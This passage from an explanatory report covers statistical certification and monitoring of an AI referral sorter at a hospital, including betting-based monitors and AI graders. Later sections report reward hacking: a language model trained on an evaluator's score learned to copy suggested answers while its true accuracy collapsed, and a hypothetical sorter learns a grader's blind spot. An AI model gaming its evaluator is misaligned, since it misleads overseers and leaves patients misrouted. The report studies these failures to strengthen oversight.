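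gRoMA repeats this for many pictures of one category and averages the results. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using 100 pictures for each. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and each category took less than 21 minutes. These scores can't support a strict failure limit, for several reasons:

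- The margin of error was 5%, which is 50 times the hospital's limit.
- The margin itself depends on an assumption. Levy and colleagues calculated it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the range of possible scores. A score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but they used a narrower range of five standard deviations on either side. With the full range, 100 pictures would guarantee nothing about an error of 5%.
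- gRoMA skips pictures that the network gets wrong before anyone disturbs them. This network was wrong about 6.3% of its ordinary test pictures, and none of those mistakes lowers the score.

The last problem is the most serious for the hospital. If the sorter misclassifies a legible letter about an unusual illness, a patient waits in the wrong queue, but the gRoMA score doesn't change.

Levy and Perl report good agreement between RoMA and exact calculations. On small aviation networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. On text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44% and 93.94% where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%, even though such data often fail the check for normality. These are close for quick estimates, but the larger difference, 0.17 percentage points, exceeds the hospital's entire limit of 0.1%. Close agreement at failure rates of 5%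 or 6% is also weak evidence of accuracy at one in a billion.

When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest testing a related kind of disturbance that does produce normally distributed scores, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The calculation is then valid, but it doesn't cover typing errors, which real referral letters contain. RoMA and gRoMA are better suited to finding which inputs a model handles badly, or comparing two versions of a model, than to certifying a failure rate.

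### Hoeffding's inequality and one in a billion

In their example of a car's emergency braking system, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. To certify it with 99% confidence, they write, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. This is true, but they don't give the answer. For a simple count of failures, even if the test finds none, the inequality requires

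n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ (2τ²) = 4.605 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials.

The exact method needs 4.6 × 10⁹ test images, 500 million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality. If a computer could test a million images a second, testing would take 77 minutes with the exact method and 73,000 years with Hoeffding's inequality.

The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows the same margin of error at every failure rate. Test results vary much less when a system almost never fails than when it fails half the time, and the exact bound accounts for this. Levy and Perl do warn that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. There is no good reason to use it for a plain count of failures, since even at the hospital's modest limit, with 95% confidence, it would require about 1.5 million clean referrals, while the exact bound requires 2,995.

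### The price of a guarantee for a small group

A test of all referrals tells the hospital very little about a group that makes up 1% of its patients. To show that the sorter meets the limit for that group too, clinicians need 2,995 clean referrals from the group itself. If they draw referrals at random from all patients, they will have to read about

2,995 ÷ 0.01 = 299,500 referrals,

which is a year and a half's supply. Selecting only the group's letters would avoid nearly all of that reading, but not the wait, because the group sends just 2,000 referrals a year. The hospital would have to pool data with other hospitals, or accept a looser limit for the group. After 2,000 clean referrals, the upper confidence bound is 1.5 per 1,000.

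Guarantees for several groups require still more clean referrals. If the hospital wants to be 95% confident about ten groups at once, the simplest method is to divide the certification error equally among them. Each group then gets 0.5% and needs 5,296 clean referrals.

deVadoss simulates an audit that does not test a small group separately. The failure limit is 5%. The system's failure rate is 2% for most users but 15%, three times the limit, for a group that makes up 1% of users. An audit of 400 cases certifies this system with a probability of 0.849. The audit includes only about four members of the group, so the system may pass even if it fails all four.

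A larger audit of the same kind is more likely to certify the system wrongly. With 1,600 cases, the probability of certification is almost 1, because the larger sample shows more clearly that the average failure rate, 2.13%, is below the limit. According to deVadoss's calculations, an auditor needs 312 members of the group, or 31,200 cases drawn at random from everyone, to have an 80% chance of certifying the group when the system works acceptably for it.

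### Testing the cases where failures happen

The hospital can avoid most of the rereading if it already knows which referrals were urgent, because only those can become failures. If one referral in ten is urgent, the hospital's limit amounts to one failure per 100 urgent referrals, so 299 urgent referrals with no failures are enough. The test that allows 12 failures needs about 1,940 urgent referrals instead of about 19,440 referrals of all kinds.

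This assumes that the share of urgent cases does not rise above one in ten and that the hospital's records include a fair sample of those cases. If the records contain only the urgent cases that somebody noticed, the test will be easier than it should be.

Engineers use a more general version of this idea, called importance sampling, for robots and vehicles. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes it in three steps. First, testers fit a statistical model to early test results to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. Next, they draw many more cases from near that boundary, along with some from normal operation. Finally, they weight each result to correct for testing such cases more often than they normally occur. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a small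 drone, this method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

Suppose that difficult letters make up 5% of the hospital's referrals, and clinicians test 2,000 of them along with 2,000 ordinary ones. They find 10 failures among the difficult letters and none among the rest. The estimated overall rate is

0.05 × 10/2,000 + 0.95 × 0/2,000 = 0.25 per 1,000.

This is a far better estimate than 4,000 random referrals would give, since those would probably include only one failure. But it isn't enough to certify the sorter. The zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 1,000 for the ordinary letters, which make up 95% of referrals, so the overall rate could still exceed the limit. The hospital would have to test more ordinary letters or find another reason to trust the sorter with them.

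Importance sampling is therefore most useful when testers know where the failures are and have good reason to believe there are few elsewhere. DNV also points out that the resulting bound depends on the simulator resembling reality and on the testers knowing how often each condition occurs in normal operation.

### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including ones that random testing would almost certainly miss. For a neural network, researchers usually try to prove that its answer stays the same whenever a particular input changes by less than a set amount. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods that compute approximate bounds could handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions or billions. In the comparison with RoMA, the program that calculated exact failure probabilities took hours on the small aviation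 networks and did not finish within its 24-hour limit on slightly larger ones.

Besides size, another difficulty is defining a correct answer. If a network labels an urgent referral as routine, a proof that small changes to the letter don't affect its answer shows only that it is consistently wrong. Proving that the answers are correct would require a precise definition of "urgent" that covers every possible letter, and the hospital uses machine learning largely because nobody can write one.

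Littlewood and Strigini raised two further objections to relying on proof. A proof can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

Proof is more promising for the conventional software around the model. The hospital might prove that every letter the model marks urgent enters the urgent queue, and that no letter disappears if the network connection drops. If the real system matched the description used in the proof, clinicians would not have to sample letters to find those failures. They would still have to reread thousands of random referrals, or hundreds of known urgent ones, to learn how often the model misjudges a letter.

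## How can a deployment be kept within its budget after approval?

A referral sorter that passed its test in January can be over its budget by June, because the letters have changed or because it passed only by luck. The hospital can lower the failure rate by having the sorter leave doubtful letters to a nurse. The hospital also has to keep checking a sample of the sorter's decisions, and it needs a rule for certifying new versions.

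### Leaving doubtful letters to a nurse

Suppose the sorter gives each letter an uncertainty score, and a nurse sorts every letter that scores above a cut-off. Engineers call this abstention. A lower cut-off reduces failures but gives the nurses more work, so the hospital wants the highest cut-off that keeps the sorter within 1 failure per 1,000 referrals. The hospital could try several cut-offs on a calibration set, a sample of letters that clinicians have already sorted correctly. But if it tries enough of them, one may appear to meet the limit by chance.

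Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each candidate cut-off as a separate certification test. If the sorter fails on k of the n calibration letters at some cut-off, the tester calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true rate were exactly at the limit τ:

p = (n choose i) × τ^i × (1 − τ)^(n − i), added over i = 0 to k.

A small p is evidence that the cut-off is safe. With N candidates, the simplest rule accepts those with p no higher than α/N, which keeps the chance of accepting any bad cut-off to at most α. A less wasteful rule tests the candidates in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most cautious, and accepts each one until it reaches a p above α. The threshold doesn't need to be divided by N because the tester must accept the first bad cut-off in the sequence before accepting any other bad one, and the chance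 of that is at most α.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a corrected average instead. They choose the least cautious cut-off for which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average loss + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ τ,

where B is the largest loss that one case can cause. If each failure counts as 1, this becomes (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ τ. The formula adds the next, unseen letter to the calibration set and assumes the worst about it. If the average over all n + 1 letters is still within the limit, and the new letter is equally likely to be any one of them, its expected loss is within the limit too.

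Here is how the two methods would work with 10,000 calibration letters and α = 5%:

| Letters passed to a nurse | Failures in 10,000 | Learn then Test: p | Corrected average, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 9 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| None | 13 | 0.86 | 1.4 |

When Learn then Test checks the cut-offs in sequence, it accepts the first three and stops at the fourth, so nurses would sort 20% of the letters, or 40,000 a year. Dividing α by six instead would rule out the third cut-off and raise this to 60,000. Conformal risk control accepts the 5% cut-off, which would leave the nurses 10,000 letters a year.

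Conformal risk control makes this saving by giving a weaker guarantee. With Learn then Test, there is at most a 5% chance that the calibration set leads the hospital to a cut-off that breaks the limit. Conformal risk control keeps the failure rate within the limit only on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The hospital draws only one, so an unlucky draw can leave it using a bad cut-off all year. For example, a cut-off with a true rate of 1.2 failures per 1,000 letters has about a 24% chance of showing nine or fewer failures in 10,000 letters, which conformal risk control would accept, but less than a 1% chance of showing the four or fewer that Learn then Test requires.

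The difference also appears in the published experiments. In one, conformal risk control set a cut-off for a program that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over the limit, though some of the variation between splits is noise from the images used for checking. In an image-recognition experiment, Learn then Test with an allowed error of 10% broke its limits in 10% of splits. Learn then Test is therefore the better choice for a hospital with one calibration set. Conformal risk control makes more sense for a supplier that sets cut-offs at hundreds of hospitals and cares about the total number of failures.

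The choice of denominator also affects whether a cut-off is acceptable. Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their example of abstention, limit the error rate among the cases the model decides. At the 20% cut-off, the sorter decides 8,000 of the letters and fails on 4. With 8,000 as the denominator, p rises to about 0.10 and the cut-off is no longer acceptable.

Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious cut-off never increases the loss on any letter. This holds if the hospital counts only the sorter's failures. If it also counts the nurses' mistakes, passing on more letters can increase the loss, because a nurse may misread an urgent letter that the sorter would have got right. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases the true loss can be almost as high as the maximum, whatever the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair,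 which is to replace each letter's loss with the worst loss at that cut-off or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system needlessly cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those whose result hardly changes when one case is added. Learn then Test has no such restriction, so it is the safer choice for a hospital that wants to count every missed patient.

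### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Both methods assume that future letters will resemble the calibration set. To check this, clinicians could reread 400 randomly chosen letters a week, about a tenth of the total, and look for urgent cases that the sorter marked routine.

The obvious way to use the results is to calculate an ordinary 95% confidence bound every week and raise an alarm if it shows that the failure rate is above the limit. But the 95% applies to one check. If a sorter is exactly at its limit and each week's letters have a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

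1 − 0.95^52 = 93%.

Pooling the letters from all weeks makes the checks overlap, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate was 10% when they checked it once, but quickly rose above that when they rechecked it as data arrived.

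The hospital could divide its 5% among the checks, but this wastes a lot of evidence because it ignores the overlap between them. If the hospital gave half of the 5% to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on, almost nothing would be left by spring. Shares that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, would still leave the 52nd check an error level of about 0.001%.

A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving a bound after every letter, with a 95% chance that *all* of the bounds are correct. Clinicians can then check the results each time and stop whenever they like. Each bound is somewhat looser than an ordinary bound based on the same number of letters.

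Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm when the lower bound on a model's current error rate exceeds the upper bound on its original rate plus a tolerance. The hospital has a fixed limit, so it would compare the lower bound with that limit instead. The method ignores changes in the input that do no harm. In a test on handwritten digits, moving the digits slightly consistently hurt the model's performance, but blurring the images didn't, even though the blurring looked bad to people. Similarly, an increase in handwritten letters shouldn't trigger an alarm at the hospital unless the sorter also fails more often.

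### A monitor that bets

Confidence sequences can be built from bets, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, letter by letter, that the sorter is failing more often than its limit allows. After each letter that a clinician rereads, the stake changes by this rule:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (X − τ)).

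X is 1 if the sorter failed on the letter and 0 if it didn't. λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler may change at any time but has to choose before seeing the next letter. With λ = 2 and the hospital's limit of 0.001, each failure multiplies the stake by 2.998 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.998. If the sorter is exactly at its limit, the bet is fair:

0.001 × 2.998 + 0.999 × 0.998 = 1.

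If the sorter is better than its limit, the gambler loses on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts with 1 and plays only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. So if the hospital raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks the stake. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process.

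| Week | Letters reread | Failures found | Stake at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 400 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 400 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 3 | 29.9 |

By the end of week 4, the stake has passed 20, so the hospital stops using the sorter and its nurses take over the sorting, as the conformance claim requires.

If the gambler instead bets that the sorter is better than its limit, the result is a certification test that the hospital can stop at any time. The hospital certifies the sorter when the stake reaches 20. With λ = 0.5, this takes about 6,000 letters if there are no failures, and about 1,400 more for each failure. A fixed-size test needs only 2,995 letters without a failure, but the hospital can't extend it after a bad result without raising the chance of wrongly certifying the sorter.

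### Small deteriorations are hard to detect

The limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real problem. If the sorter's failure rate rose to 3 per 1,000, the gambler with λ = 2 would typically need about 2,300 letters to reach 20. Rereading that many would take nearly six weeks, and the sorter would miss almost 70 patients in that time.

A rise to 1.5 per 1,000 is much harder to detect. The same gambler would lose money on average and might never raise an alarm. A smaller bet of λ = 0.5 would detect the rise, but only after about 28,000 letters, or 69 weeks, when the hospital's one-year claim would already have expired. The hospital can split the stake between the two bets, but detecting the large rise then takes about 2,800 letters instead of 2,300.

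The simulations that deVadoss used to study fallback costs show the same pattern. The monitor caught every jump in the failure rate from 2% to 20%, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, still above the 5% limit, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases in just 45% of runs, after 490 cases on average. It reduced average failures per run only from 100 to 84. These results are also optimistic, because the simulated monitor learns immediately and without error whether each case was a failure. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows mathematically that smaller deteriorations have longer expected detection delays.

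A long period of good performance makes detection slower still. Suppose the sorter fails at half its allowed rate for ten weeks. The gambler's stake will typically shrink to about 0.003, and if the failure rate then rises to 3 per 1,000, detection will take about 17 weeks instead of six.

The hospital could start a new gambler with a fresh stake every week and raise an alarm when any of them reaches 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this method, but it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. With weekly checks at 5%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks, so a good sorter might set off two or three a year. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) also starts new tests regularly, to certify control systems on recent data, but divides a single error allowance among them. This keeps the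 limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, though later tests need stronger evidence.

### Tests on language models and agents

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether such guarantees hold for modern AI systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses betting to certify systems of AI agents, because teams tend to watch a dashboard and release the system when the number looks good. It also describes a case in which the guarantee fails, where a hidden coin toss decides whether an agent succeeds at every task or fails at every task. The agent's success rate on each task is 50%, so it shouldn't pass a test that requires more than 50%. But a gambler whose money grows by half with each success will have more than 20 times the starting stake after eight successes, which is enough to pass the test. This happens whenever the coin toss makes the agent succeed, so the probability of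 a false certificate is 50% instead of 5%.

The guarantee requires the chance of failure on the next case to be within the limit whatever happened before, so an average rate within the limit is not enough. A faulty scanner at one clinic could violate this assumption by spoiling a whole batch of letters, which is another reason to draw the sample at random from all clinics.

A betting certificate is also never withdrawn once issued. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* confirms that its software kept a certificate through 340 failures in a row. This is correct behaviour for a test that checks only whether the evidence ever reached the threshold, but anyone who relies on the certificate needs a separate monitor to detect later deterioration.

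*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance that an unsafe output from a language model causes no alarm, which betting monitors can't do. In a test on factual errors, the limit held, but strict limits led to many false alarms. False alarms were more frequent for a Claude model, which made fewer mistakes, than for a Mistral model. A hospital with a good sorter would face the same trade-off, because nearly every letter its monitor could flag is harmless.

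*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) audits a system that uses a language model to extract patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The auditor may choose each test case based on earlier results. Two e-processes run in parallel, one testing the claim that the system has no failure modes and the other testing the claim that the auditor will find one. In the paper's example, the audit detected that the system was not robust. Other runs ended in a pass or without a conclusion. The method is good for finding weaknesses, but like AIUC-1's tests, it doesn't give a failure rate that the hospital could use in its error budget.

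In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) monitor many cut-offs at once on real datasets, some of which change naturally over time. Their false-alarm guarantee holds for each cut-off separately. If the hospital watched ten cut-offs and always switched to whichever looked best, it would have no guarantee for the ten combined unless it corrected for their number.

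### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Rereading letters is expensive, so the hospital might have a second AI model check the sorter. The model's mistakes would bias the result, but prediction-powered inference can remove the bias with a small number of human labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

failure rate according to the model, on many letters
+ (failure rate according to clinicians − failure rate according to the model), on a few letters.

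Suppose the model checks 50,000 letters and reports 50 failures, or 1 per 1,000. Clinicians read another 5,000 letters and find 6 failures. The model reports 4 of these and no others. The correction is (6 − 4) ÷ 5,000, or 0.4 per 1,000, which raises the estimate to 1.4 per 1,000.

The clinicians' letters alone would give an estimate of 1.2 per 1,000, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.5. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, so the 5,000 human labels with the model give as precise an estimate as 12,000 would without it.

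That gain depends on a very accurate checker. If the model also raised a false alarm on 1% of letters, the correction would rest on about 52 disagreements instead of 2, and the standard error would rise to about 1.4 per 1,000, nearly three times what it would be using the clinicians alone. When failures are rare, even a checker that is right 99% of the time can therefore make the estimate less precise. A more general version of the formula multiplies the model's figures by a weight, which the hospital can reduce if the model is unreliable.

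In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this estimate with a confidence sequence. They tested the method on a small language model that answered benchmark questions, including medical ones. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true answer and 15 with answers from another model. Harder questions began at step 200, and the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the true answers. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

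So the guarantee held, but the benefit was modest because most of the delay remained. Better checkers shortened the delay more. The average alarm came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the automatic answers, compared with 509 for the weakest checker. Zhang and colleagues also tested a monitor that used no true labels on images that gradually became noisier, and it never raised an alarm. The hospital should therefore keep some clinicians rereading letters even if its automatic checker seems excellent.

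### Certifying each new version

Suppliers update their software, and each new version needs a new certificate. If the hospital tests 24 versions at a certification error of 5%, and all are exactly at the failure limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also let accuracy decline gradually, as it can across generations of 510(k) devices. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies rules for the kind of pre-authorised updates the FDA allows. In its simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple rules, including one that compares each update with the current version at a fixed error level. Rules that limited the total error prevented most of the bio-creep and still approved most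 of the good updates.

The hospital avoids bio-creep by comparing every version with the same limit of 1 per 1,000, but it must still decide how much of the allowed certification error each test may use. deVadoss compares three schedules. *Halving* gives the first test half of the total allowance, the next a quarter, and so on. *Resetting* gives every test the full 5%. *α-investing* subtracts from the allowance for each test and adds to it when a system passes.

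*Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the exact rule for α-investing. With a target of 5%, the hospital would start with a budget of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it tests a version at an error level of 2% and the version fails, it subtracts 0.02 ÷ 0.98, which leaves about 0.027. If the version passes, it adds up to 0.05, for a total of up to 0.0975. The hospital can therefore run more tests after a series of good versions, but a series of bad ones would use up the budget.

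deVadoss simulated 24 re-entries, each with a test of 400 cases and a failure limit of 5%. On average, 70% of the systems were good, with a failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

| Schedule | Good systems certified | Runs with at least one false certificate | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | At most a 5% chance of *any* false certificate |
| Resetting | 94% | 23% | Nothing across the series |
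| α-investing | 92% | 34% | A limit on false certificates relative to all certificates |

Halving the error level is safe but soon rejects almost everything, partly because the simulated tests stayed at 400 cases as the level shrank. The hospital could enlarge its tests instead, since each halving adds only about 700 letters to a test that allows no failures. By the 24th version it would need about 19,600 letters without a failure, which is a lot but not impossible. However, a good sorter would often fail such a test unless the hospital enlarged it further and allowed a few failures.

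In this simulation, resetting certified more good systems than α-investing and issued fewer false certificates. Most of the systems were good, so α-investing built up a larger error allowance and could use looser tests. α-investing does better when most systems are bad. If a firm submitted 24 systems that were all exactly at the limit, resetting would certify about 1.2 of them on average. α-investing would certify at most 0.05 on average, however many the firm submitted.

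The guarantee α-investing provides is also hard to interpret. It limits the expected number of false certificates divided by the sum of the expected total number of certificates and 0.95. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that this ratio of two averages can differ greatly from the average share of false certificates, and doesn't describe any single series of tests. A regulator that oversees thousands of certificates may find this guarantee useful, but a hospital with one sorter wants to know whether its own certificate is false.

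A firm could also evade any of these schedules by splitting one deployment into several, each with a fresh allowance. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes that the regulator set one allowance for the whole firm and let the firm divide it among its deployments. Changing conditions are harder to handle. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that existing methods for controlling error across a series of updates work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. That is unlikely over several years of hospital referrals.

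If the hospital knows roughly how many updates to expect, it doesn't need any of these schedules. With four versions a year, it can test each at an error level of 1.25%, which keeps the chance of any false certificate that year to 5%. A test that allows no failures then needs 4,380 letters instead of 2,995, which adds about 46 hours of a clinician's time for each version.

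## What can make a statistical certificate wrong?

In the earlier test, clinicians find 9 failures in 20,000 random referral letters, and the sorter passes with an upper confidence bound of 0.79 per 1,000. The 5% chance of error covers only bad luck in drawing the sample. The bound can also be wrong because the sampled letters differ from those the sorter will process, because the clinicians overlook failures, or because the sorter performs better during a test than in use. Rereading more letters in the same way doesn't fix any of these problems.

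### Testing on the wrong mix of letters

If the case mix in use differs from the one in the test, the overall failure rate can differ from the tested one by at most

share of cases that changed type × (highest failure rate of any type − lowest),

as deVadoss proves. (The share that changed type is half the sum of the differences between the declared and actual shares, ignoring their signs.)

The sorter in the earlier budget fails on 0.76 in 1,000 letters overall. Its rate is highest for handwritten letters, at 4 per 1,000, and lowest for complete typed ones, at 0.25. If a tenth of all letters change from complete typed ones to handwritten ones, the rate can rise by at most

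0.1 × (4 − 0.25) = 0.375 per 1,000.

In this case it rises by exactly that much, because the letters move from the easiest type to the hardest. The new rate is 1.135 per 1,000, or 227 failures a year. The hospital can also use the formula in reverse. A test bound of 0.79 leaves a margin of 0.21 below the limit, enough to cover a change of type in up to 5.6% of letters.

The formula needs a failure rate for every type of letter, so it can't help if a clinic starts sending transcribed voice messages that nobody has tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues more generally that a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test cases to the real ones. It compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a measure of text similarity, requests within a benchmark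 scored about 0.18 against each other but only 0.06 against the real questions. The benchmarks are clearly a poor sample of ordinary use, but they may still resemble what attackers write, which the comparison didn't examine.

A hospital can get the right mix of letters by drawing them at random from its own records, but a supplier that tests its product before it has customers must declare a mix.

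### A penalty for declaring an easy mix

deVadoss proposes that a regulator compare the declared mix with the real one and charge for the difference. Each real case gets a score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the declared shares and what the case turned out to be. Suppose the supplier declares 90% typed letters and 10% handwritten ones:

- a typed letter scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02;
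- a handwritten letter scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

If only 70% of letters are really typed, the false declaration has an average score of 0.50. An honest declaration would average 0.42, the lowest possible. The regulator multiplies the average score by a penalty weight, measured in units of the certificate's value to the supplier. At a weight of 5, the false declaration adds 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 certificates to the penalty, so the supplier gains from it only if it raises the chance of certification by more than 40 percentage points.

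deVadoss tested this on 500 simulated deployments with eight types of case, a failure limit of 5% and audits of 400 cases. In 421 of them the true failure rate was above the limit, so any certificate would be unsupported.

| Penalty weight | Deployments in which honesty pays best | Chance of an unsupported certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.457 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.342 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.012 |
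| 10 | 88% | 0.002 |

If every deployer were honest, the chance would also be 0.002, so a weight of 10 removes nearly all the harm. About one deployer in eight still gains by exaggerating a little. No finite penalty can stop this completely, because the benefit of a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the penalty grows with its square.

As written, the scheme also charges honest suppliers. In the example above, an honest declaration at a weight of 10 would cost 4.2 times the value of the certificate. The regulator could refund that part, since it depends only on the real mix. Letting an outsider see and classify the cases would be harder. deVadoss suggests using the logs of cloud platforms and app stores, but a hospital can't easily share its referral letters that way. The penalty also misses changes within a type. If doctors' handwriting got worse, the sorter would fail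 more often, but the supplier's declaration would still be accurate.

### Graders who overlook failures

The bound of 0.79 assumes that the clinicians recognise every failure. Suppose they overlook one in five but never report a failure that isn't there. They then find failures at 0.8 times the true rate, so the bound has to be divided by 0.8:

0.785 ÷ 0.8 = 0.98 per 1,000.

The sorter still barely passes, and a change of type in 1% of letters could now put it over the limit. Without the correction, the hospital would have certified a sorter with as many as 12 reported failures, even though the corrected bound for 12 failures is about 1.2. The test that allows no failures would need 3,744 letters instead of 2,995. With only 2,995, a sorter exactly at its limit would pass 9% of the time rather than 5%.

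To measure how many failures the clinicians miss, the hospital could hide 50 known failures in their pile. If they miss 10, the best estimate of their miss rate is 20%, but the 95% upper bound is about 32%. Dividing by 0.68 instead of 0.8 raises the bound on the sorter's failure rate to about 1.15 per 1,000, and the sorter no longer passes. The hidden letters must also be as hard to recognise as the sorter's real failures, many of which may concern unusual illnesses that people misjudge too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI graders, whose error rates can depend on what they grade, so a tester generally can't measure those rates on one system and apply them to another.

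AI graders also raise false alarms. The share of cases that a grader flags is

false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to adjust the pass mark, with an allowance for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose an AI grader finds 80% of the sorter's failures and wrongly flags 1% of its correct decisions. It would flag 10 letters per 1,000 from a perfect sorter and 10.8 from one exactly at the limit, so the hospital has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Under the paper's formula, clinicians would have to check the grader on about 43,000 correctly sorted letters to give even a perfect sorter a 50% chance of passing. Without the grader, they could certify the same sorter by rereading 2,995 letters themselves.

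The method is much more useful when failures are common. In experiments with real language models that classify toxic comments, it kept the false certification rate near the 5% target, and with a capable grader it passed good models considerably more often than a test on human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) solves the same equation for the true rate and adds a confidence interval. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That may be enough to compare two chatbots, but it is too wide to check the hospital's limit of 0.1%.

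Adding graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors made by a different kind of grader. Giving a grader more information can help more. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports that a grader that saw only the outcome of an AI agent's work caught 34% of the runs in which the agent used the wrong tool, while one that examined the steps caught all of them. When grading the referrals, clinicians could look up what later happened to the patient as well as reread the letter.

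### When the grader has also trained the system

A grader's mistakes do more damage if the supplier used the same grader to train the sorter. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, analyses training methods meant to keep a system within safety limits with a stated probability. It finds that relying on learned evaluators or other proxy data can create dependencies that break the assumptions behind the guarantee, so a system can appear certified while violating its safety limits.

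Suppose the supplier's AI grader wrongly treats every letter that mentions a follow-up visit as routine, and the supplier trains the sorter by rewarding it whenever the grader approves. The sorter learns to mark all such letters routine. The grader may have missed 20% of failures before training, but it may miss nearly all of them afterwards, because training has removed the failures it could detect. Dividing the bound by 0.8 then no longer corrects for the failures the grader misses.

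*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this failure in a small language model trained on arithmetic and rewarded according to a learned evaluator's score. The score rose to 0.959 while the model's true accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318, because the model had learned to copy a suggested answer almost every time. Checking 5% of the answers against the truth prevented the collapse, but only if the training method weighted those checks correctly.

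The workshop paper derives conditions under which certification becomes valid again. As a practical safeguard, *ProxyGuard* (2026), which deals with synthetic and other substitute data, requires an audit sample that played no part in building the proxy, training the model or choosing its cut-offs. The hospital would therefore need fresh letters and clinicians' own verdicts. If it adjusted the sorter in response to the results, it would need another fresh sample to certify the adjusted version.

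### Many letters from one clinic

The exact bound treats every letter as a separate piece of evidence. Letters from the same clinic often share a template, a scanner and a few authors, so the sorter tends to get many of them right or wrong together. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (letters per clinic − 1) × correlation.

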